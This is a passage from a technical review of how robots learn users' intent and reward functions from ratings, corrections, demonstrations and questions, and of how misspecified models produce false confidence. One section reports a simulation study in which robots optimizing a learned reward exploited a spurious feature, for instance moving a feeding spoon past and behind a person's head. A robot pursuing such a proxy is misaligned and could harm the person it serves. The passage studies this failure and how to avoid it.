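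In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) avoid category boundaries. Their method, R4, picks one run from each category, ranks the runs by predicted reward and compares each run's rank with its category. They prove that R4's solutions are exactly the reward functions that rank every higher-rated run above every lower-rated one. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors and that the model can represent the user's reward function.

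Even perfect ratings can fit many reward functions. If a user calls route A good, B neutral and C bad, then rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit, and so do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. The second set justifies taking a greater risk of ending up on C for a chance of A, rather than settling for B.

In a study of R4, eight people each rated 100 clips in one or both of two simulated tasks. Each person chose how many rating categories to use, and the choices ranged from 4 to 12. In both tasks, R4 learned faster and reached a higher reward than White and colleagues' method. The researchers measured success by the reward function built into each simulation, although participants often gave different ratings to runs that earned similar rewards under it. The study therefore shows that R4 can learn a standard task from human ratings, but it didn't measure how well the result matched each person's own standard of good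 performance.

### Uncertainty in a learned reward function

A learned reward function scores each run, but the robot also needs to know how far to trust that score. Most recent work on this problem concerns language models, whose developers train reward functions on people's choices between pairs of answers. The methods could apply to robots, but the error rates may differ from those measured for language models.

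*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty. Two of them train several versions of part of the reward model and treat disagreement between the versions as uncertainty. No method was consistently best. The underlying language model's size and previous training mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that kept that model fixed did much better if it had already learned to predict human preferences.

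Two versions of the model can agree completely about which answer is better and still give different numbers, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any choice. To reduce this false uncertainty, the researchers penalize versions whose rewards drift away from zero. Disagreement can show a shortage of data, but it doesn't reliably show bias in the data, because ten models trained on one lenient user's ratings would probably agree with each other.

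Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, allow for differences between people. In their model, the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 0 is

1 / (1 + exp(−σ · (r₁ − r₀)))

This is the noisy-choice formula for two options with rewards r₁ and r₀, except that σ replaces β and varies from person to person. The method estimates σ from background information about each person. A negative σ describes someone who tends to choose the worse answer. Because σ, like β, means little unless the scale of the rewards is known, the method fixes part of the formula for σ in advance.

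The output includes a confidence interval for each reward. A cautious system can use these intervals to choose the option with the highest lower limit. Suppose route A's estimated reward is 1.5 with a margin of 1, and route B's is 1.2 with a margin of 0.2. The lower limits are 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so a cautious system would choose B.

### Complaints followed by demonstrations

A user doesn't have to rate every run. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a robot that does a series of different tasks for one person. The person says nothing while the robot's behavior is acceptable. When it isn't, the person flags the mistake and demonstrates what the robot should have done.

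The reward in each task has two parts. The robot knows the part specific to the task, such as a reward for parking in a space. It doesn't know the part that stays the same across tasks, such as consideration for other drivers. An engineer describes this unknown part with d numbers, each between −1 and 1, and the robot learns them as follows:

1. The robot keeps a region containing all the values that are still possible, and plans as if the values at its center were right.
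2. If the policy loss exceeds a tolerance ε, the person flags a mistake and demonstrates the best behavior.
3. The demonstration does better than the robot's plan under the true values, but not under the values at the center. The robot can therefore cut the region through its center and discard one side.
4. The robot encloses what is left in a new region and carries on.

With a single unknown number, each mistake halves the range of possible values. With more unknowns, the region shrinks more slowly, because the new region also takes in some of the discarded values. Amin and colleagues prove that

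number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

For a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 48 mistakes with two unknown numbers and about 1,065 with ten. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes any method makes grows at least in proportion to d · log(1/ε), where d is the number of unknown numbers and ε is the tolerance.

The limit holds for any sequence of tasks, however long, but it rests on strong assumptions. The person's underlying preferences must stay the same, and the d numbers must be able to describe them. The person must also notice every loss above ε and demonstrate optimal behavior. Amin and colleagues defend the requirement to notice on the grounds that a loss the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake.

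A limit on the total number of mistakes also doesn't indicate when they will happen. A delivery robot that makes the same trip every day might go a year without a complaint and then make several mistakes in its first week in another town. A long period without complaints is therefore weak evidence that the robot has understood the user's wider preferences. If the robot can choose its own tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs to learn these preferences grows only with log(1/ε), because well-chosen tasks test many preferences at once.

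### Feedback on the behavior or on the improvement

The ten-ratings calculation treats a rating as an assessment of the run itself. TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, similarly treats feedback given while the robot is acting as an assessment of its actions. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that TAMER learns to predict the feedback for each action in each state, allowing for the delay in people's responses. In TAMER's basic form, the robot then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. This assumes that the person has already taken each action's long-term consequences into account.

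*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues that people also respond to how the robot has been behaving. Its experiments found that whether trainers gave positive or negative feedback for an action was influenced by the learner's current policy. For example, trainers may praise a new skill warmly and then stop once the robot has mastered it. The paper's alternative to TAMER, called COACH, interprets feedback as the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the robot's current policy π:

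advantage(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

Here V_π(s) is the value of the current policy, and Q_π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a first and following π afterwards. For a user who wants "fast", with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the three routes, COACH predicts this feedback:

| Route the robot usually takes | Feedback on A | Feedback on B | Feedback on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | +2 | +1 | 0 |
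| B | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| A | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The user praises a trip by route B if the robot usually takes C, but complains about the same trip if the robot usually takes A. TAMER would treat these as inconsistent ratings of the same action. It could also wrongly infer from fading praise for route A that the user no longer likes that route.

If the robot always takes A, the advantage of A is 0 whether the user wants "fast" or "low traffic". Under COACH's reading, feedback on those trips therefore can't help the robot tell the two intents apart, and the ten-ratings calculation would be invalid. The robot would have to try another route, such as B, which should bring a complaint from a user who wants "fast" and praise from one who wants "low traffic".

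Comparisons of the two methods are less conclusive than the finding about trainers. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compared TAMER with a version of COACH in a simulated grid, using three kinds of artificial feedback. The COACH version learned well from all three. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantage feedback, though the paper notes that it did well with advantage feedback in other experiments. COACH has also worked outside simulation. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) recounts how a person used it to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to navigate and follow.

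The wording of the request probably affects how a rating should be interpreted. "Rate this delivery from 1 to 5" asks the user to judge the whole trip, while a thumbs-up button available at any time is better suited to comments on progress. An engineer can test this by showing users the same run after a series of better runs and after a series of worse ones.

### Lenient users, changing standards and poor execution

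Even when a rating is a verdict on the run, the robot has to know how strict the user is. The fall to 18% assumed that the user would accept only 40% of runs based on a wrong interpretation. Suppose a lenient user would accept 80% of them, and still 90% of runs based on the right one. The same ten ratings then give odds of

403 × (0.9 / 0.8)⁴ × (0.1 / 0.2)⁶ = 403 × 1.60 / 64 = 10.1

The robot's confidence falls only to about 91%, because a lenient user's ratings barely depend on whether the interpretation is right.

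If the robot thinks the user is equally likely to be strict or lenient, its confidence falls to about 30%. This is closer to the strict figure because a lenient user would rarely give such low ratings. Even if the robot had misunderstood, a lenient user would call exactly four runs satisfactory in only about one of every 180 sets of ten runs.

A robot can learn how lenient a user is from their ratings of runs that are bad under every listed intent, such as a delivery that leaves the parcel in the rain. A user who accepts such runs will probably accept a wrong route too.

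Users can also change their standards. Kharyal and colleagues cite research on how people's internal standards shift over time, and R4 lets users add or merge categories as the robot improves. White and colleagues mention fatigue and wandering attention as further causes of inconsistency and leave them to future work. The ten-ratings calculation ignores the order of the ratings, so it gives 18% whether the six complaints are scattered or all come at the end. Complaints clustered at the end could mean the user has become stricter or now wants something else. Asking the user to re-rate a recording of an early run would show whether their judgment had changed, though not why.

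Low ratings may also have nothing to do with intent. Suppose the robot damages the parcel on half of its trips, and the strict user accepts only 10% of those trips whichever route the robot took. The user then accepts 50% of all trips if the interpretation is right and 25% if it is wrong. The same four satisfactory ratings now slightly raise the robot's confidence:

| Assumption about the ratings | Satisfactory if the interpretation is right | Satisfactory if it is wrong | Confidence after 4 out of 10 |
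|---|---|---|---|
| Strict user | 90% | 40% | 18% |
| Lenient user | 90% | 80% | 91% |
| Strict or lenient, equally likely | 90% | 40% or 80% | 30% |
| Strict user, half of parcels damaged | 50% | 25% | 99.8% |

The robot can improve on these averages by recording which parcels it damaged. If five of the six complaints were about damaged parcels and every other parcel arrived intact, confidence is about 99.9%. If only one complaint was about a damaged parcel, confidence is about 57%.

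Bad luck causes a similar problem. Amin and colleagues point out that one run's total reward is partly random, so a person generally can't tell from it whether the robot's policy is good. In the single-run version of their method, the person instead judges each action and starts a demonstration from the point where the robot went wrong. A delivery robot could ask its user to rate its choice of route and its driving separately. A physical correction during the trip can also show which action the user objected to.

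## Correcting the interpretation during the task

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee to a table, and a person pushes the arm down because the mug is too high. Most robots designed for physical contact use impedance control, which lets the arm give way like a spring when someone pushes it and return to its planned path when they let go. The push moves the arm but doesn't change the robot's reward function, so the person has to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table.

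In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues treated a user's push on the robot as evidence about the reward function. Their robot revises its reward function during the task and replans the rest of the movement.

### From a push to new reward weights

The robot scores a trajectory ξ, which is a complete path through the task, as a weighted sum of features:

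R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁·Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂·Φ₂(ξ) + …

Each Φ is a feature total, such as how close the mug stays to the table, and each θ is the weight the person gives that feature. A designer supplies the features, but the robot doesn't know the right weights. It could apply the noisy-choice formula to every possible push, but calculating the long-term value of each one would take too long while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues use a faster approximation:

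1. The robot estimates the trajectory the person intended, ξ_H, by bending its own planned trajectory, ξ_R, in the direction of the push. The formula is ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H, where U_H is the push, μ sets the size of the bend and A sets how the bend spreads along the path.
2. It assumes that the person noisily prefers trajectories with a high reward but doesn't want to push harder than necessary:

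   P(ξ_H | θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

3. To turn this into a probability, the robot would have to add up the same expression over every trajectory the person might have wanted. An approximation around ξ_R replaces that sum, which leaves exp(θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²). The effort term doesn't contain θ, so it has no effect on the choice of weights.
4. The robot combines this with a bell-shaped prior centered on its initial weights θ₀, with variance α. The most probable weights maximize θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update for one push, and later pushes add to it in the same way:

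   θ_new = θ_old + α·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

If a push raises the "close to the table" total by 0.4 and α is 1, the weight on that feature rises by 0.4. The new weight applies to the rest of the task, so the robot will also stay low over a second table that nobody has pushed it toward. If the user pushes the robot for a reason that no feature describes, the push still changes the weights of any features it affects.

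Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with 10 people and a seven-jointed arm. The arm tilted a cup, carried it too high or carried it over a laptop, and participants had to correct it. They pushed with significantly less force and for less time when the robot learned from their corrections than when it used impedance control alone, and its movements came closer to the intended ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.10, compared with 1.70 for impedance control. They didn't find the learning robot more predictable, and one said that after a hard push it seemed to "fall into another mode". The researchers had chosen the correct behavior and shown it to participants, and only one weight was wrong in each task.

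When a robot is learning several weights at once, a push can teach it something the person didn't mean. Someone pushing the arm toward the table may also tilt the cup. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) therefore tried updating only the weight of the feature that a push changes most. In a simulation with a clumsy user, this reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

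In a study with 12 people, the robot learned better weights by updating one feature at a time when both the cup's angle and its height were wrong. When only the height was wrong, this rule protected the angle weight, which was already right, but the robot learned the height weight less accurately. The rule didn't significantly reduce the time or force people used. *Physical Interaction as Communication* also treats successive pushes as independent once the weights are fixed, whereas *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) looks for connections between them.

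### Tracking how uncertain each weight is

Updating on a push gives the robot a best guess but no useful measure of confidence. In the approximation above, a push moves the center of the bell curve but leaves its variance at α, so the robot would be as uncertain after a hundred pushes as it was at the start. In practice, the robot keeps only the best guess and plans as if it were correct.

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replaced the fixed α with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the user's weights, and the measurement is the set of feature totals along the corrected trajectory. For a single weight, the filter uses four numbers:

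- P is the variance of the robot's current estimate.
- M is how much the user's preference may drift between corrections.
- N is the variance of the error in a correction.
- H is how much the feature total of the best trajectory changes when the weight changes.

After each correction, the robot calculates

K = (P + M)·H / (H²·(P + M) + N)

θ_new = θ_old + K·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

P_new = (1 − K·H)·(P + M)

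With several weights, P, M, N, H and K become matrices. The formula for the weight is the same as before except that K replaces α, and K shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose the weight for staying near the table starts at 0 with P = 1, and that M = 0, N = 0.25 and H = 0.5. The user makes two corrections, which raise the feature total by 0.4 and then 0.3:

| Corrections | Weight with fixed α = 1 | Weight with the filter | Variance P | Probability that the weight is above 0 |
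|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 85% |

The last column is a form of intent confidence. After two corrections, the robot is 85% confident that the user wants the mug kept low at all. If no table were nearby, H would be 0 and the same movements would leave the variance at 1.

The formula for P doesn't contain the correction, so the robot can calculate how much it would learn from a situation before the user does anything. Losey and O'Malley use this to choose a starting position or a virtual scene where a correction would reduce the uncertainty most. When no more corrections are available, the robot can plan cautiously by preparing for the worst case among weights one standard deviation above and below each estimate. For example, if it doesn't know whether the user minds coffee being carried over the table, it carries the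 coffee around the table.

The same property makes the variance a poor guide to whether corrections contradict each other. If the second correction had been upward and lowered the feature total by 0.6, the estimate would have returned to 0, but the variance would still have fallen to 0.33. The robot would be more certain that the user didn't care about height, even though the user might have changed their mind or pushed by accident.

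Losey and O'Malley tested the filter in simulation on a robot carrying coffee near a laptop and a table, with 48 possible layouts. They deliberately broke the filter's assumption about errors by having the simulated user move only the worst point of each trajectory toward where it should have been. The filter still learned the weights faster and lost less reward than the simpler update, even though the researchers set that update's α at each step to match the filter's average K. Choosing the layouts helped most when the robot already had a good estimate for one weight and a poor one for the other. The experiment had no human users, and its measures don't show whether the reported variances matched the actual errors.

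### Acting, asking or handing over control

A robot that knows how uncertain it is can work out whether a question is worth asking. The value of an answer is the average reward the robot expects if it hears the answer before choosing, minus the average reward of the best choice it can make now:

value of asking = average over answers of (best average reward given the answer) − best average reward now

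The robot should ask the user what they want if the answer would raise its expected reward by more than the interruption would lower it. Suppose the delivery robot is 60% confident that its user wants "fast". Taking route A now has an expected reward of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A clear answer would let the robot pick the right route every time, for a reward of 2, so the answer would add 0.8.

The robot can also hand over control and let the user steer it remotely. Suppose a question costs the user 0.3 in reward units and steering costs 0.7:

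| Situation | Act now | Ask | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confident, answers always understood | 1.20 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| 60% confident, one answer in four misheard as the opposite | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 95% confident, answers always understood | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.30 |

Handing over is best on a noisy street, where the robot often mishears the answer. At 95% confidence, the answer is worth only 0.1, so asking isn't worthwhile for a single delivery. But if the robot expects to make 20 similar deliveries and has no other way to learn what the user wants, one answer is worth 2.0 in total and the robot should ask. The conformal thresholds described earlier don't include this calculation. They trigger a question whenever more than one intent remains, even if the answer matters little.

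The penalties are the hardest numbers to justify. An interruption during dinner bothers the user more than one in an idle moment, and the robot has to learn this from the same user whose preferences it is unsure about.

The methods for learning from pushes ignore the value of asking questions. To make planning fast enough, Bajcsy and colleagues have the robot plan as if it will know the true weights at the next step, which gives it no reason to ask. Losey and colleagues found that further shortcuts, such as keeping only the best guess, did little harm in a small simulation, where the normalized loss was 0.62 with them and 0.55 without. However, both versions assumed the robot would know the weights at the next step, so the comparison doesn't show what it could have gained by asking.

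### Finding what the demonstrations left unclear

A question also has to be about the right thing. Someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or weren't paying attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this ambiguity by giving each feature its own rationality parameter:

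P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁·θ₁·Φ₁ + β₂·θ₂·Φ₂ + …)

The demonstrations depend only on the product of β and θ for each feature. If the product for the laptop is near zero, either the user gives the laptop no weight (θ = 0) or they didn't attend to it (β = 0). More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't show which is true.

Merker and colleagues' method looks for neglected features and asks about them:

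1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it.
2. It compares the variation with that of simulated demonstrators, some of whom optimize the feature and some of whom ignore it. This is necessary because a normal amount of variation for one feature may be large for another.
3. It calculates the probability of every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set. Four features give 16 sets. A language model, GPT-5.2 in the experiments, first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to a fork.
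4. It fills in a fixed sentence, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations with that feature in mind.
5. It learns from both sets of demonstrations, using a low β for the neglected features in the original set and a high β for them in the new one.

In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more. The method recovered more of the true reward than asking about random features did, although its advantage varied when the first ten neglected two features.

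The researchers then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured the change in reward as a fraction of the range between the worst and best test trajectories.

| Before the new demonstrations | Average change in reward |
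|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot showed its current behavior | −0.016 |
| Robot named the unclear feature | +0.021 |

The gain was statistically significant but small, at about 2% of the range. Much of it came from the different β values in step 5. With those values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without them, the named-feature condition also lost reward (−0.017). Naming the feature still matters, because otherwise the robot has no good reason to assume that the person attended to it. People who only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had got wrong.

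Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Five people preferred this condition, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. The study didn't test the method for finding neglected features, because the researchers made sure the robot always named the right one. They also told participants that all four features mattered, so nobody could reply that they didn't care about the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

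### How showing the robot's interpretation changes what users do

A robot can also display its current interpretation and let the user decide whether to step in. Losey argues in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* that people teach better when they know what the robot does and doesn't understand. But the display changes how the user behaves, and the robot is learning from that behavior.

*Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) measured how people's input changes when they can see a robot's estimate of their goal. In its first two studies, a robot arm helped people reach one of several objects, and in half of the trials a screen showed how likely the robot thought each object was to be the goal. In one study, 25 online participants watched the start of an animated movement and chose whether to guide the robot or let it continue.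 In the other, another 10 people steered a real arm with a gamepad. In both studies, people gave significantly less input when they could see the probabilities.

Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that users step in more when the displayed goal is wrong and let go when it is right. This is plausible, but their reported tests compare only the total amount of input. The tests show that people let go more often, but not that they step in more when the robot is wrong.

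The researchers then changed how the robot interprets input when its probabilities are on display. For each possible goal g, the robot calculates a cost for the user's input a from the current position s:

cost = distance(s + a, g) − distance(s, g) + b(g)·‖a‖

Here b(g) is the probability shown for the goal, and a lower cost makes the goal more probable. The earlier version left out b(g), so effort added the same amount to every goal's cost. Suppose the screen shows 80% for the fork and 20% for the spoon, and the user makes a movement of size 0.1 that brings the arm equally close to both. The earlier version would leave the probabilities unchanged. In the new version, with β = 10, the fork's probability falls to 69%, because a user who wanted the fork and could see that the robot favored it would have had little reason to push the arm.

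Twelve people tried the new version on three kitchen tasks, such as fetching salt or pepper. They used significantly less input on every task than with the earlier version and rated the robot better at predicting their goals.

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot's inference the same and varied only the display. The camera-and-joystick system, taken from their 2025 paper, scores objects by direction and distance. The 25 participants put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling under six conditions: steering without help, help without a display, and help with one of four displays. The displays were either visual or spoken, and gave either the robot's top guess alone or several candidates with confidence scores.

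All four displays significantly increased how much of the time the robot's predicted goal matched the user's. They also reduced how often the prediction switched between objects, the study's measure of corrective input. The displays didn't differ significantly from one another on either measure, so showing the top guess was enough. Confidence scores might be more useful if they were calibrated, but this system's scores were designed to rank objects.

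| | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the visual display of the top guess | 24% | 48% |
| Preferred the visual display of all candidates | 52% | 16% |
| Trust without a display (out of 7) | 4.40 | 4.56 |
| Trust with the visual display of the top guess | 5.28 | 5.52 |

Only the increase in trust for sorting was statistically significant. The sorting task had more clutter, and one participant said they hadn't looked at the labels or numbers.

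### When silence is not approval

If users let go when the robot is right, the robot can treat a lack of input as evidence that it has understood. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the user knows what the robot is about to do. Suppose the delivery robot is 60% confident in "fast" and the user says nothing as it sets off. With illustrative rates of silence, Bayes' rule gives:

| What the user can see | Silent if the robot is right | Silent if it is wrong | Confidence after one silent trip | After five |
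|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear display, which the user is watching | 95% | 20% | 88% | 99.97% |
| Only the robot's movement | 70% | 60% | 64% | 76% |
| Nothing, because the user is in another room | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

A robot that always used the rates for a watched display would report near certainty after five trips in all three cases. If the user had been in another room, the justified estimate would still be 60%. An engineer who measured the rates while participants watched a screen could easily build this error into a home robot.

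The revised method of Hoegerman and colleagues has a related weakness. When the user gives no input, the cost is zero for every goal, so the robot's probabilities don't change. But a separate rule gradually gives the robot more control of the movement whenever the user stops steering, whether they are satisfied or have put down the gamepad to answer the phone.

One remedy is to estimate how the user gives signals along with what they want. *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) tests this on a simulated robot that sorts screws into short and long. Some users point out the longest screw that still counts as short, while others point out any short screw. A robot that estimated both the user's habit and the cutoff made fewer errors over time than one that assumed the same habit for everyone. The method assumes that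 the robot's behavior doesn't affect the user's habit, although the display studies suggest that it may. Losey and O'Malley suggest that the robot could allow for such changes by gradually giving less weight to older evidence.

The delivery robot can use the same idea to account for whether its user is paying attention. Suppose the user is equally likely to watch the display on every trip or on none. The robot's confidence that the user wants the fast route then peaks at 73% after three silent trips and falls back toward 60%, because the longer the silence, the more likely it is that nobody is watching. A direct question is much more informative. If the user would answer yes to "Fast route?" 95% of the time when they want it and 5% of the time when they don't, one yes raises the robot's confidence from 60% to 97%.

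## How a fixed list produces false confidence

Most of the delivery robot's confidence figures so far have depended on the assumption that the user's real intent is on its list. If it isn't, the probabilities still add up to 100%, because Bayes' rule divides by a total that covers only the listed intents. If the user's choices were a million times less likely under every listed intent, the posterior would stay the same. The posterior therefore shows how likely "fast" is relative to "low traffic", but not whether either is right.

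### Twelve trips by A and eight by C

Suppose the user wants route A on dry days and route C on wet days. Neither listed intent describes this, and the robot doesn't record the weather. Over 12 dry days and eight wet days, the user takes A 12 times and C eight times. With equal priors and β = 1, each choice of C cancels the evidence from one choice of A. The four remaining choices of A give odds of 2,981 to 1, so the robot is 99.97% confident that the user wants "fast".

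The likelihoods behind that ratio are less reassuring:

| Explanation | Probability of this exact sequence |
|---|---|
| "Fast" | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| "Low traffic" | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Routes picked at random | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Any particular sequence of 20 choices is improbable, so a low probability alone isn't a warning sign. But these trips are almost nine times as probable under random picking as under "fast". The robot is nearly certain of an interpretation that predicts the user's choices worse than random guessing does.

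A goodness-of-fit test can reveal the problem because it checks one intent without comparing it with the others. "Fast" predicts route C on 9.0% of trips, or about two in 20. The probability of eight or more is

Σ (from k = 8 to 20) of (20 choose k) · 0.09ᵏ · 0.91²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0002

"Low traffic" does far worse. It predicts route A on 9.0% of trips, so the probability of 12 or more trips by A is about 2 in 100 million. Both intents also predict about five trips by B, and the chance of seeing none is only 0.4%. The absence of B trips doesn't affect the posterior, because both intents make the same wrong prediction about them.

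A failed test doesn't show whether the intent or β is wrong, because it checks both together. If β were 0.5, "fast" would predict C on 18.6% of trips, and the probability of eight or more such trips would rise to about 2%. If the user took their preferred route on all 20 days, even their real intent would fail a test with β = 1, which predicts that route on about 13 days and gives all 20 a probability of 0.03%. A robot can also estimate β from the choices and treat a low value as a warning.

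### Why more data makes it worse

If the user keeps taking A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, the robot's confidence and the evidence against its interpretation grow together:

| Trips | Confidence in "fast" | Chance of so many Cs, or more, if "fast" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.1% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 0.02% |
| 100 | Over 99.9999999999% | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence explains this growth. It measures how badly a set of predictions fits what really happens. If p(x) is how often the user takes route x and q(x) is how often a listed intent predicts it, then

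D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

The divergence is 0 when the predictions match the real frequencies, and large when q gives a low probability to something that happens often. For this user, it is 0.53 for "fast" and 0.93 for "low traffic". On average, each trip adds the difference, 0.40, to the logarithm of the odds in favor of "fast", so after n trips the odds are about exp(0.40 · n). Because the formula uses only the difference, the robot would become confident just as quickly if both divergences were ten units higher.

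Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, a posterior based on a wrong model ends up confined to a particular set of candidates. According to *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006), the probability concentrates near the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. If the candidates include the right intent and the right model of the user, that divergence is 0 and the robot finds the right answer. Otherwise, the probability concentrates near the closest wrong answer.

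Sometimes several candidates are equally close. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles. If each day were equally likely to be wet or dry, the delivery robot would have this problem, because "fast" and "low traffic" would have the same divergence and the odds between them would drift at random. After 100 trips, there is a 76% chance that the robot is more than 99% confident in one of them, although neither is better. A run of wet or dry days could later make it just as confident in the other.

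### Missing features and intents that depend on context

The weather is a missing feature, meaning that it matters to the user but isn't in the robot's model. The robot can't fix this by shifting probability between "fast" and "low traffic", because neither covers the weather.

Recording the weather wouldn't be enough either. In a weighted sum of features, a weight on rain would add the same number to all three routes' rewards on any given day, so it wouldn't affect the choice. The robot needs an intent that depends on context, such as one that gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0 on dry days and 0, 1 and 2 on wet days.

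Suppose an engineer adds this intent with a prior of 1% and splits the rest equally between the other two. After the same 20 trips, the new intent has a probability of more than 99.999%, and "fast" has a probability of about 0.0006%, down from 99.97% with the original list. The robot could identify the right intent despite its low prior, but only because the intent was on the list.

An engineer who kept weather records could find this error without guessing the intent, but would first have to suspect that the weather mattered. If the weather were unrelated to the user's choices, the chance that all eight trips by C would fall on the eight wet days would be 1 in 125,970.

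### Intents that agree until conditions change

A wrong intent can also fit all of the user's choices. Suppose the user wants the fastest route, and route A has always been both the fastest route and the main road. If the robot lists "fast" and "main road" with the same rewards, their probabilities stay at their priors and the robot rightly remains unsure which is correct. If it lists "main road" but not "fast", the user's choices will fit that intent perfectly, and the error won't show until roadworks make A slow.

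Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this failure in simulation. They trained neural networks to predict which of two robot runs had the higher true reward, using 52,326 comparisons, and then trained robots to maximize the predicted reward. For comparison, they trained other robots on the true reward:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
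|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In almost every training run of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. Both decrease as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head, so the robot could get a higher reward by doing that than by feeding the person. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the robot's bad behavior than for the behavior of the robot trained on the true reward.

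The accuracy figures weren't wrong, but they described runs like those in training. Once the robot started maximizing the learned reward, it looked for situations where the reward was high, including ones that the training runs had never reached. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the same problem by splitting a learned reward into two parts:

learned reward = α · true acceptability + (1 − α) · spurious feature

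Maximizing this sum can favor outputs that score well only on the second part. In the paper's example, training on such a reward lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward looked predictive before training.

The best remedy is more varied evidence. Tien and colleagues recommend wider coverage in the training data and asking people for more feedback as the robot learns. A few runs that ended behind the person's head and were rated as failures would have helped distinguish distance from signed difference. For the delivery robot, one trip on a day when A is slow would be more informative than another hundred normal days.

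### Options the user didn't have

The robot may be wrong about which options are open to its user. Suppose the delivery robot's user travels on foot and route A has no sidewalk. The user wants "fast", so they take B on seven of ten trips and C on the other three. This is about what the noisy-choice model predicts when only those two routes are open.

A robot that knows about the sidewalk is 98.2% confident in "fast" after these trips. A robot that assumes the user could have taken A learns nothing from the seven trips by B, because B is then equally likely under both listed intents. It counts the three trips by C as strong evidence against "fast" and becomes 99.75% confident in "low traffic".

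*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the problem with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. The paper sorts such errors into five classes and reports 24 simulated cases of each, in grid worlds where a robot had to reach a goal and deal with lava. In the table, regret is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative value means that the error helped.

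| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best one? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

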